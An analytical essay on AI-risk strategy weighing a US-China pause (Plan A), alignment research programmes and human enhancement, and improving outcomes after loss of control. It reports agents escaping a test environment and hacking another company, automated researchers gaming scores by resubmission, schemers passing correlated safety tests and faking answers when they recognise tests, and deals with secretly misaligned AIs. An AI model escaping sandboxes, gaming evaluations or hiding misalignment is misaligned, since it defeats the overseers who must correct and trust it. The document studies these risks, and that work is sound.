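A pause reduces the risk to 7% only if it lasts and people use the time well. The table starts from a risk of 75% without a pause and changes one assumption at a time. The figures in every row but the first are illustrative.

| What happens after the pause begins | Risk of doom with the pause | Survival gained from 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| It works as intended | 7% | 0.068 points |
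| It has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the old risk returns | 41% | 0.034 points |
| It has a 50% chance of collapsing into a faster race with a 90% risk | 48.5% | 0.027 points |
| A hidden project has a 10% chance of success, with a 90% risk if it succeeds | 15.3% | 0.060 points |
| There is a 30% chance that better algorithms make small computers dangerous, with a 95% risk if they do | 33.4% | 0.042 points |
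| It only delays the same danger | 75% | 0 |

These failures can also add up. If a pause has a 30% chance of collapsing into a faster race, a 30% chance of being undone by better algorithms, a 10% chance of losing to a hidden project and a 30% chance of working, the risk of catastrophe is still 67%. Raising the chance of such a pause by 0.1 percentage points then lowers the risk by only 0.008 points, about an eighth of the original figure.

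A pause that might collapse can do more harm than good. If the risk after a collapse is 90%, the pause makes doom more likely overall when its chance of collapsing is above 82%. This is why the plan to destroy new data centres matters. Kokotajlo's colleague Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, accepts that expanding data centres during the deal makes sense only if governments can reliably verify their use and destroy them, and if faster progress brings large benefits. Researcher Tom Davidson would prefer to ban new data centres and allow more progress on algorithms, because after a breakdown it would take years to build the missing computing power. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but worries that nobody can undo a dangerous algorithm.

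Hidden projects look like a smaller problem, at least for the first ten years. The Astral Codex Ten essay cites the group's calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A lets AI advance partly so that the inspected projects stay ahead of any secret one.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with. One critic of Plan A expects researchers to find and publish a method so efficient that a modest computer could run a superhuman system. He wants governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as they do with nuclear weapons research. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their methods. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he is open to stricter rules if governments become willing to impose them.

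In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone defending the scenario's model argues that sudden leaps using little computing power have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. This is some reassurance about a ten-year pause, but much less about a fifty-year one, since ordinary progress would have made chips and algorithms far better by then.

Regulators might also fail to slow algorithmic progress. A reader imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to decide whether an Indian company's new training method was dangerous while other complaints piled up. By the time the agency acted, several companies would have copied the method. The reader doubted that such a system could more than halve the speed of progress, and thought governments would be better at controlling chips. Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, shares some of this worry. He thinks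 the plan would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the first few years.

A pause can also last for years and achieve little. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten role-playing exercises that start with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. On average, these have gone much better than the group's exercises without a deal. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without finding out what companies used it for. Few researchers could work with advanced AI, so alignment barely improved. A new US government then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

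Exercises like these show what the participants find plausible, and are weak evidence of what would happen. But they illustrate the claim in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that the amount of useful safety work matters more than the length of the slowdown. Someone campaigning for a pause should therefore care about what the pause would let researchers do.

A pause that only delays catastrophe still has value. If it gives eight billion people ten more years each, raising the chance of such a pause by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 60 million years of life, allowing for the 25% chance that they would have survived anyway. The same increase in the chance of a pause that works would be worth about 220 million years to people alive today, if they had 40 years left on average. The difference would be far larger for someone who also counts future generations, because a delay alone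 would not save them.

### How the odds moved in 2026

*AI 2040* presents its own proposal, Plan A, as a long shot. The five authors who gave figures put its chance at between 3% and 15%, and all five thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely outcome. 80,000 Hours gives Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance.

Later in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the request, which he found very encouraging. That month, OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

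By early August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. By Lifland's risk figures, the three points Plan A gained would raise the chance of survival by 1.4 points if they came from Plan D. The other seven points Plan D lost would add about one more, even if they all went to Plan C, where one company slows down a little. But these estimates are one forecaster's impressions, and the authors disagree with each other by much more than three points.

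Companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. The company stopped training again in September and said it would resume only when it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, asked for coordination within the industry and between countries.

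These events show that a company can stop training when it is frightened, which some people had doubted. They are much weaker evidence about whether a treaty could work, because OpenAI could end its pauses whenever it chose and the pauses did not limit its rivals.

Donald Trump, whose government would have to negotiate any treaty before 2029, said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the remark alongside a new agreement with China to communicate about AI safety. The channel could help governments respond to an accident, and regular contact between officials may make later negotiations easier, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build. The president's refusal is evidence against a pause in the next two years, but weaker evidence against Plan A, which the scenario leaves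 to whoever wins the 2028 election.

In *AI 2040*, serious regulation begins only after a deal with China, but in August its authors suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese developers too. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research and development. He argued that cutting that share to about 10% would slow the race and free computing power for safety work and useful products. A campaigner can work for a limit like this even if she thinks a treaty is out of reach.

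### Whether governments would agree

Critics of Plan A mostly doubt the politics. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an outside review, asks how strong each government's incentive to cheat would be and whether the race has only one winner. The reviewer adds on the Bayesian Investor blog that AI may one day help enforce such agreements, but that these tools will still be weak when Plan A has to rely on them. A reader of the original announcement thought politicians wouldn't connect AI with China as the scenario requires. He expected the US government to take over the companies if voters became angry enough about AI, which is simpler to explain than a treaty.

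Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is on course for a "really scary status quo", and he and his co-authors expect that fear to make drastic policies possible. Kokotajlo points out that governments have often done the opposite of what they promised two years earlier. He thinks people in Washington are good at judging what is politically possible now but bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the economy.

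He also compares Plan A to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact despite little trust, because both countries face a common danger (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks AI gives governments a better reason for restraint than nuclear weapons did, since a country's own missiles are very unlikely to attack it.

That reason works only if leaders believe in the danger. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see a deal as giving up a victory, and the leading AI companies, which the authors expect to oppose Plan A strongly, will encourage it to think so. The researcher Richard Ngo worries that the scenario makes this worse, because talk of a race with China suggests that somebody could win it. Kokotajlo admits that Ngo may be right. A campaigner who argues badly for a pause can therefore make one less likely, in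 which case the rise in the formula above is negative.

None of this shows that the chance of Plan A is zero, and it doesn't have to be high for a pessimist to think the plan worth pursuing. Even if the chance were 1%, doubling it would raise the probability of survival by about half a percentage point, by Lifland's estimates.

### What a pause could cost

People who want faster progress will object that a pause delays cures and wealth along with the danger. Under Plan A, people would lose less than the word "pause" suggests, because companies would keep developing AI up to the level of human experts. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called growth like that close to "science fantasy", and the outside review also thought the later growth figures were too high. But if AI is much less useful than Plan A predicts,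 people would also lose less by slowing it down.

Whether a pause would save lives depends on p(doom), even under assumptions that strongly favour speed. Suppose superintelligence, if it goes well, immediately ends death from disease and old age, and a pause delays it by ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so up to 600 million lives would be lost to the delay. Someone who puts doom at 75% expects two billion of the eight billion people alive today to survive without a pause. With a pause, only 7.4 billion would live to see the outcome, but the expected number of survivors would still be higher if the pause cut the risk by more than two percentage points. For someone who puts doom at 5%, even a pause that removed all the risk would lose more lives than it saved. The two sides would agree more if they also counted future generations, who lose far more from extinction than from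 a ten-year wait.

Waiting is also dangerous. The Astral Codex Ten essay mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing political systems, any of which a well-designed AI might help prevent. The essay argues that these dangers are a reason to limit the delay to decades, but that they are small compared with the danger from AI in the next five years.

Another objection is that a pause gives governments too much power. Under Plan A, American and Chinese officials would decide which methods were safe and how companies could use their chips, and a president who wanted to become a dictator might abuse that power. Kokotajlo rejects the objection outright, arguing that each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator. If nobody can race ahead, a six-month lead no longer lets one company or government dominate the rest. Publishing training methods would also make it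 harder for anyone to build an AI system that secretly serves its owner.

Kokotajlo makes a good case that a race would concentrate power more than Plan A would, but not that Plan A is safe. In one of his group's exercises, researchers solved alignment, and the US president then became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. He accepts that Plan S might protect against this better, since nobody would command an army of superhuman systems.

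A pause could also do harm if alignment is tractable. Suppose that in a world where it is, the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause and 15% with one, perhaps because the deal breaks down and the race restarts with more chips. Suppose also that in a harder world, a pause cuts the risk from 95% to 60%. Someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely should want the pause, because it lowers her overall risk by 15 percentage points. She should oppose it only if she thinks the harder world has a probability below one in eight.

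She can reduce the harm by choosing a pause that responds to evidence. Under Plan A, governments that found alignment easy could raise the ceiling sooner. Under Plan S, they would learn this more slowly, because nobody would be building the systems that might show it.

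## Long-shot research programmes in alignment and human enhancement

A pause only gives people time, and somebody still has to use it to find a way of surviving superintelligent AI. To a pessimist, most of the candidate approaches look like *long shots*, which will probably fail but would change the outcome if they worked.

A funder who expects doom should look for programmes that offer a believable route to survival in the worlds where alignment is hard, because ordinary work may be enough in the easier ones. A small chance of success is not in itself a reason to fund a programme. The programme also shouldn't depend on several other unlikely successes, and it should do little harm if it fails.

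Early signs of failure also lower the average cost of a success. Suppose a programme costs $20 million and has a 5% chance of working, so each success costs $400 million on average. Now suppose that after spending the first $1 million, funders can identify and stop four in five of the doomed programmes without stopping any good ones. Only 24% of programmes go on to spend the other $19 million, and the average cost of a success falls to about $111 million.

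A funder should also check whether an applicant's stated odds are consistent. An applicant may think that a hopeless world has a 0.1% chance of survival, and that her programme, if funded, has a 1% chance of saving it. She is then claiming that the programme would do ten times as much good there as everything else people will do combined. She could be right if nobody has tried anything like it, but she should be able to explain why.

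### Understanding agents mathematically

MIRI originally set out to develop a mathematical theory of agents, a precise account of what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself and keep its goals as it changes. Such a theory might let engineers predict a superintelligent system's behaviour before switching it on. This would be most valuable in worlds where trial and error fails because a mistake would be fatal.

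Progress in alignment research has been discouraging. MIRI now prioritises policy and public communication over research. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked there for seven years and concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve the alignment problem. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he doesn't think anyone alive today is smart enough either.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has worked on *heuristic arguments*. These resemble mathematical proofs about how a neural network behaves, but new information can overturn them. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) dismissed this work as "galaxy-brained math proofs" and complained that very little research of any kind came with a plan for solving the core difficulties within five years.

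Researchers who want AI with provable guarantees would write a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of harm, then run only systems with a proof that they will stay harmless. A computer can check the proof but not whether the definition leaves out something people care about.

AI systems may be able to help finish work that theorists begin. In the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one contributor recommends working now on problems that researchers could, with a few years of effort, put into a form AI systems can help with, and gives ARC's theory as an example. If theorists could reduce part of alignment to well-posed conjectures, AI systems could search for proofs and people could check them.

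Theoretical research also complements a pause. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if companies carry on as they are. He pointed out that MIRI, Wentworth and Steven Byrnes have almost no use for large amounts of computing power, so limits on chips would slow the companies but not these researchers. If the theory fails, the loss is mostly a few salaries, though a partial success might help somebody build a dangerous agent.

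### Looking inside the models

In 2023 Olah called interpretability a high-risk, high-reward bet. He hoped it would show whether alignment was as hard as pessimists fear, but he thought it might well not succeed in time.

Tools for inspecting models have improved. Researchers can train simple detectors on a model's internal states, or feed those states into a copy of the model and ask the copy to explain them. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) notes that researchers can probably do this without the model detecting it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes *introspection adapters*, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in earlier training. The technique works on models trained in very different ways.

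Interpretability researchers can find out early if their programme is failing, because they can give a model a hidden goal and see whether their tools find it. But the programme's benefit depends on other efforts. Yudkowsky objected that after a warning the managers wouldn't know what to do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tools catch deception in time, a 10% chance that governments then halt development, and a 50% chance that the halt leads to survival. The programme then adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, and doubling the chance that governments respond would help as much as doubling the chance that the tools work.

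The tools could also miss a problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts measurements of a model's internals among the proxies for alignment. Developers rely on proxies because they can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Somebody then has to judge how far to trust a reassuring measurement, and trusting it too much could lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

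### Alignment research by AI systems

The programme with the most striking recent results has AI do the research. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

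Five AI researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. For each test, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

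The AI researchers tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another, its geometric mean would be 60%. If it closed 90% on one and nothing on the other, it would score zero, so a method had to close some of the gap on every test to score above zero.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test that the AIs doing the research had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The AIs beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

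Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But AI labour was far cheaper, at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

A second experiment is closer to what a pessimist needs, because a weaker system worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of score that the researchers reported. The two models were also only two points apart on an index of AI capabilities, which is far smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligence.

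Pessimists doubt that these results extend to superintelligence mainly because the ten failures come with tests. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish tasks with clear answers from "fuzzy" ones, where experts can disagree about whether the work is good. Deciding whether a new system is safe enough to release involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. If people train AIs to do research by rewarding work that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people can't see, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research.

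Another concern is how researchers combine evidence. Suppose a scheming system has a 30% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 0.0006% chance of passing all ten. If there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets it through every time, the chance of passing all ten is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share flaws of this kind.

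The danger accumulates because each generation of AI would help to approve the next. If each approval had a 5% chance of being mistaken, the chance of at least one mistake in ten approvals would be about 40%, and a single mistake could release a system that takes control.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly automated researchers resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, and they warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do worse. For a pessimist, this suggests that automated research is a good way to speed up work that people can check, but is less likely to help in worlds where alignment is hardest. It may also do harm if it makes a company confident enough to build the next system.

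People disagree about how much human research today matters if AI will later do most of the work. On an *additive* model, humans and AI contribute to one total, so if humans have done 10 units of work and AI will do 1,000, doubling the human work adds about 1% to the total. On a *multiplicative* model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so doubling their understanding doubles the useful output.

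Chen and colleagues found that starting the AI researchers from a human expert's idea didn't improve their results, which supports the additive model for failures that tests can measure. But Bowkis and colleagues' argument supports the multiplicative model for fuzzy tasks. A pessimist who thinks the hard part of alignment is fuzzy therefore has a reason to fund human research now, even if AI will soon do most of the research.

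### Making people smarter

Benson-Tilsen responded to his failure at MIRI by trying to produce better researchers. He promotes *reprogenetics*, biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. In *New cause area* (2026), he says it would most likely raise intelligence and that more resources could speed it up.

Yudkowsky also sees enhancement as a main way out, provided that something delays AI first. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, published on the website for his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that today's researchers probably can't solve alignment on the first critical try. It suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and develop a theory that works. It adds that humans share basic motives and have some chance of telling which very clever people are kind.

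In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, argues that greater human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AI. He applies a *reversal test*. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a surprising coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one. He adds that new ideas should help safety more than they help dangerous AI, because people who build safe superintelligence must get it right the first time, while people who build dangerous AI can learn from their failures. He also argues that there would be less reason to gamble on AI if human geniuses were already curing cancer.

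The reversal test is a good argument about which world would be safer in the long run, but it leaves out timing. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if human-level AI arrives within 15 years. Beren expects the technology for large-scale enhancement to take 15 to 30 years, and the enhanced children to need at least another 20 to become useful scientists. He puts the total at 40 to 50 years, including some years for them to solve the problem.

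Supporters still see value in getting enhanced researchers sooner. Suppose there is a 5% chance that superintelligence arrives between 40 and 50 years from now, and that enhanced researchers would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in that case. Having them in 40 years instead of 50 would raise the overall chance of survival by one percentage point. A commenter on *New cause area* found this kind of argument partly convincing and would have a funder put some money into enhancement as a hedge, but prioritise direct work on alignment.

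Enhancing adults would be faster if it worked. When someone in the discussion of *AI 2040* asked about a proposal to edit the genes in adult brains, one of its authors replied that he now considered it far too optimistic without big breakthroughs. He thought changing the genes of future children was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Another supporter thought that approach was very likely to raise IQ by two standard deviations, or 30 points, and pretty likely to raise it by three to six standard deviations. These are enthusiasts' estimates, and nobody has tried anything close to this in people.

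A reader of the same announcement asked why Plan S, the long shutdown, left out human enhancement. Kokotajlo replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world could prepare for superintelligence, along with better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors. He also worried that the gifted children it produced might race to build superintelligence, and get there sooner because they were smarter.

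The reader argued that humanity should use the time a pause provides for enhancement, raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, and that most enhanced people would want to stop those who raced. Kokotajlo said this would take at least 40 years or so even if everything moved extremely quickly, because most parents would wait to see how the first children turned out. He also pointed out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs, so intelligence doesn't seem to stop people from racing.

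In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists ways enhancement could backfire. It might speed up theoretical AI research the most, because that work depends on difficult ideas. Regulators would struggle to control such research, since it needs only ordinary computers. Extra intelligence would speed up regulation less, because regulation depends more on explaining and negotiating. Alignment research could move faster and still come too late to prevent a catastrophe. He also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, so nobody could reserve it for people who promise to work on safety.

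Beren mainly objects that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Developers can copy an AI system, pause it, return it to an earlier state and read some of its thoughts, but they can do none of this with a person. This objection is serious for a plan to create a new population, and Beren calculates that a trillion dollars a year could produce ten million enhanced people annually. The objection is much weaker against a plan for a few thousand gifted researchers, who would have no obvious way to dominate everyone else.

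Another critic, in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, doubts that someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. But supporters mostly hope that such people would get the AI's design right before anyone turned it on, which doesn't require outwitting it afterwards.

Enhancement could therefore lead to safety even if alignment is hard, but nobody would know for about 20 years whether the children could do the alignment research. It may also do harm if nothing is restraining AI development when they grow up. For both reasons, its value depends heavily on a long pause.

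### Research needs time

Most long shots depend to some degree on a pause. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of success if researchers get twenty years and no chance otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that they get that long. The programme adds 0.10 × 5%, or 0.5 percentage points, to the chance of survival. Doubling either the 5% or the 10% raises that to one percentage point.

When two chances multiply, a funder should compare proportional gains. Raising the chance of getting twenty years from 10% to 11% is worth as much as raising the programme's chance of succeeding in that time from 5% to 5.5%, because either change raises the combined chance by a tenth. So if both improvements cost $10 million, it doesn't matter which one the funder buys.

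The same reasoning gives a rule for splitting a budget. Let x be the money spent on winning a pause and y the money spent on research, and suppose the two chances of success grow in proportion to xᵃ and yᵇ. The product of the two chances is largest when x/y = a/b, so the best split depends on how quickly each chance grows with spending, not on how small either chance is. If doubling the money raises the chance of a pause by a fifth and the chance of a research success by a tenth, about two thirds of the budget should go to the pause.

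A pause is more valuable relative to research because many programmes can use the same twenty years. But some research would help even without a pause, which counts in its favour.

| Situation | Chance of survival now | Gain from doubling the chance of twenty years | Gain from doubling one programme's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme, 5% with the time and 0% without | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
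| Ten independent programmes, each 5% with the time and 0% without | 4.0% | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| One programme, 5% with the time and 1% without | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |

With ten programmes, doubling the chance of a pause adds about thirteen times as much as doubling one programme's chance of success. Campaigning for a pause is therefore a better use of money unless doubling its chance costs more than thirteen times as much as doubling a programme's. That is possible, because treaties are expensive compared with small research groups. The third row applies to tools that could help a company's safety team next year. A funder who expects no pause should prefer those tools and give very little to enhancement.

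A funder who spends everything on securing a pause also risks being unprepared for one. Governments might agree to a pause suddenly after a frightening accident, and there would then be plenty of money for alignment but few people who knew how to use it. Keeping several small research groups going is a cheap way to avoid wasting the first years of a pause.

### When to make many small bets

Suppose a funder has $100 million for research and expects researchers to get the time they need. The first $10 million gives any programme a 5% chance of success, and each further doubling of its funding adds one percentage point. Putting all the money into one programme gives about an 8.3% chance of success, while splitting it equally among ten independent programmes gives a 40% chance that at least one works.

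That advantage depends on finding ten equally good ideas. If the best has a 5% chance of success and each of the others has half the chance of the one before it, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 9.7%. The ideas may also all rest on the same assumption. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each idea has a 25% chance of success when it is, the chance of at least one success is 19%. Ten funded teams that share a theory of intelligence are therefore less diverse than they look.

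One large bet is better than several small ones when a programme achieves nothing below a certain size. Beren's version of human enhancement needs eggs and sperm grown in a laboratory, artificial wombs, cheap genetic tests for embryos, huge studies of which genes matter, and probably reliable gene editing. Funding only one of these might achieve very little. A few people can make progress on mathematical theory or interpretability, so small grants suit those fields better.

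Small bets can work well when unsuccessful attempts are quick and inexpensive to identify, as automated research shows. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers could try about 150 methods for addressing a failure because each took half an hour to train and a test ranked the results. Funders of long-shot research rarely get results this quickly, but they can still fund an inexpensive first stage. For example, the author who gave up his optimism about editing adult brains is starting an organisation that will spend a year surveying possible ways to enhance adults and the obstacles to each.

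## What work can achieve if control is lost anyway

A pause or a research programme can fail to prevent doom and still leave the world better than it would have been. The calculations so far leave this out because they give every form of doom a value of zero. But an AI that takes control might kill everyone, leave people to live comfortably on Earth, or fill other star systems with suffering.

Let survival have a value of 1, let p be its probability, and let w be the average value of the worlds in which AI takes control, on the same scale. Then

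total value = p + (1 − p) × w.

Raising w by 0.01, or 1% of the value of survival, adds 0.01 × (1 − p) to the expected value. If doom is 99% likely, this is worth as much as adding 0.99 percentage points to the chance of survival.

| Chance of doom | Value of improving takeover worlds by 1% of the value of survival | Value of one bit of progress on survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 2.4 points |
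| 50% | 0.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 4.5 points |
| 99% | 0.99 points | 0.98 points |
| 99.9% | 0.999 points | 0.1 points |

If the chance of doom is 99%, improving takeover worlds by 1% of the value of survival is worth about as much as doubling humanity's chance of survival. At 99.9%, it is worth about ten times as much as doubling that chance. Unlike most safety work, this improvement becomes more valuable as the odds get worse, though it may not be easy to achieve.

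The value of prevention also depends on how good takeover worlds would be. If survival is worth 1 and takeover is worth w, one more percentage point of survival is worth 0.01 × (1 − w). If w is 0.5 because AI would probably treat people well, prevention is worth half as much as it would be if w were 0. If w is −1 because AI would probably cause vast suffering, prevention is worth twice as much.

### Avoiding the worst failures

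Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) is about suffering on that scale. Gloor argues that an AI with no interest in causing pain might still cause a lot of it through what it builds in pursuit of its final goal. It might run enormous numbers of worker programs that can suffer, simulate the evolution of life to learn about possible alien rivals, or fight other AIs for resources. Most of this assumes that computer programs can suffer, which nobody has established.

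According to Gloor, AI will bring about a utopia only if the right people build it, know how to give it values, describe those values well, and avoid mistakes in how it makes decisions. Avoiding the worst outcomes might require much less. He calls measures that aim for this *fail-safe*, meaning that if people lose control, the AI at least causes less suffering than it would have otherwise.

One such measure is a backup goal, a simple and modest aim that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is to give experimental systems a harmless practice goal, in case one of them unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. Gloor admits that a backup goal might not switch on when it should, and that careless developers might not bother with one. Developers today shape a system's behaviour through training and can't write a goal into it directly, so they would first need a way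 to train in a reliable backup. Gloor offers arguments for these measures but no experiments.

Gloor also warns about *near misses*, in which developers almost succeed in aligning an AI. An AI that tries to create happy beings but has a slightly wrong idea of what makes them happy might fill the universe with miserable ones. That would be worse than what an AI that cared only about paperclips would do. Partial progress on alignment could therefore do harm. Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% but also raises the chance of a near miss from 1% to 3%. If a near miss is as bad as survival is good, the project does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real alignment research makes near misses more likely. Gloor advises working first on the mistakes that would lead to the worst near misses.

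### Choosing the character of a misaligned AI

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, asks which traits people should want in an AI they have failed to align. He suggests that it should have no desire to frustrate others out of spite, and ideally some concern for what humans want.

Finnveden argues that developers might be able to give an AI some of these traits even if they can't align it, because some traits may be much easier to influence than others. It may be very hard to build a powerful AI that lets people correct it, but a lack of spite might be common under some kinds of training. Spite seems more likely to develop if developers train an AI only on games in which one player's gain is another's loss. Developers could study such effects now and choose their training methods accordingly.

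Finnveden also suggests *surrogate goals* as protection against threats. Suppose an AI cares about people, and a rival threatens to torture them unless the AI gives way. If the AI also cared about something harmless, such as keeping a certain pattern on a screen, the rival might threaten the pattern instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the rival believes the AI cares about the pattern.

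It isn't always clear which traits would help. Finnveden's list includes *diminishing returns*, where each extra unit of resources matters less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI is easier to bargain with because it has less to gain from taking everything. But Gloor worries about AIs whose goals are easy to satisfy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would have few resources to spare for anything else, while one that wants to protect a single paperclip could use whole galaxies for simulations and defences, which might contain suffering. He accepts that the second AI may be easier to compromise with, so a developer who could choose between the two still wouldn't know which was safer.

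Nobody can safely test how an AI would behave after taking control. Training it to behave well in ordinary situations may produce only a shallow change that disappears in strange ones. Finnveden suggests testing models in situations deliberately unlike those in training to see which traits persist. Developers might also train several models in different ways and release the one that does best, but he calls this a "hail-mary" because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

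There is some evidence that such traits can be measured. Finnveden cites research by Perez and colleagues, who used large numbers of questions to measure how models' inclinations changed with model size and with training on human feedback. This shows that training affects how today's models answer questions, but not that the effects would last in an AI able to overpower humanity.

### Whether an AI would spare people

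An AI that wanted to use the whole universe might still leave people alive, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. By the figures Soares used in the 2024 exchange discussed earlier, one star is about one part in 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², of the resources such an AI could eventually control. Finnveden thinks the AI could also stop humans from competing with it using few resources and without making them much less happy. If so, even a very slight concern for people might be enough for the AI to spare them.

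But the concern would have to be of the right kind, because an AI with a slight interest in keeping humans around might keep them in conditions they would hate. Sparing them could also mean giving up more than a star's resources. One of Soares's critics pointed out that keeping everyone physically alive might delay the AI by a year, which could matter far more to it than the resources.

An AI that doesn't care about people at all might still spare them as part of a trade. On the *many-worlds* interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and humanity may survive in some of them. The survivors could use part of their universe to make whatever the AI in another branch wants, such as paperclips, on condition that it spares the people there. The branches can't communicate, so each side would have to predict what the other would do, and the AI would spare people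 because it predicted that survivors elsewhere were making what it wants.

Soares doubts that the survivors could afford it. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion, which is about 1 in 2³⁰. The survivors have one universe to divide among a billion doomed branches, so each of those could receive at most 1 part in 2³⁰. They must also work out which doomed civilisations really existed, since they can imagine vast numbers that never did. If they have to spread their payments over 2ᵘ candidates for each real one, the most each can receive is

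1 / 2³⁰⁺ᵘ of a universe.

That is enough for a star only if u is 45 or less. Soares's best guess was that u would be above 50 even if the survivors used enormous resources to narrow the search, and he thought it could easily be 1,000.

His critics mainly disputed how many branches survive. They thought chance events matter too much for the surviving share to be as small as 1 in 2⁷⁵, and one put the lower limit at roughly one in ten billion. Even if this is right, it leaves room for u to be only about 42, so the dispute depends on how well the survivors could identify real civilisations, which nobody has a way to measure. Finnveden, who considers trade with distant civilisations more generally, thinks such trade is reasonably likely to lead an AI to spare people. The dispute rests entirely on argument, and someone persuaded by either side would have little reason to be confident.

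### Deals before a takeover

People could also make a deal with an AI directly, while they still have something to offer. In the scenario that opens Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a company uses an AI called CoCo-Q to automate software engineering in March 2028. Its safety team can't tell whether CoCo-Q is secretly misaligned. CoCo-Q never tries to take over, but a more capable successor deployed that December eventually does. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a deal might have prevented this if CoCo-Q had revealed its misalignment or done useful safety work in return for payment.

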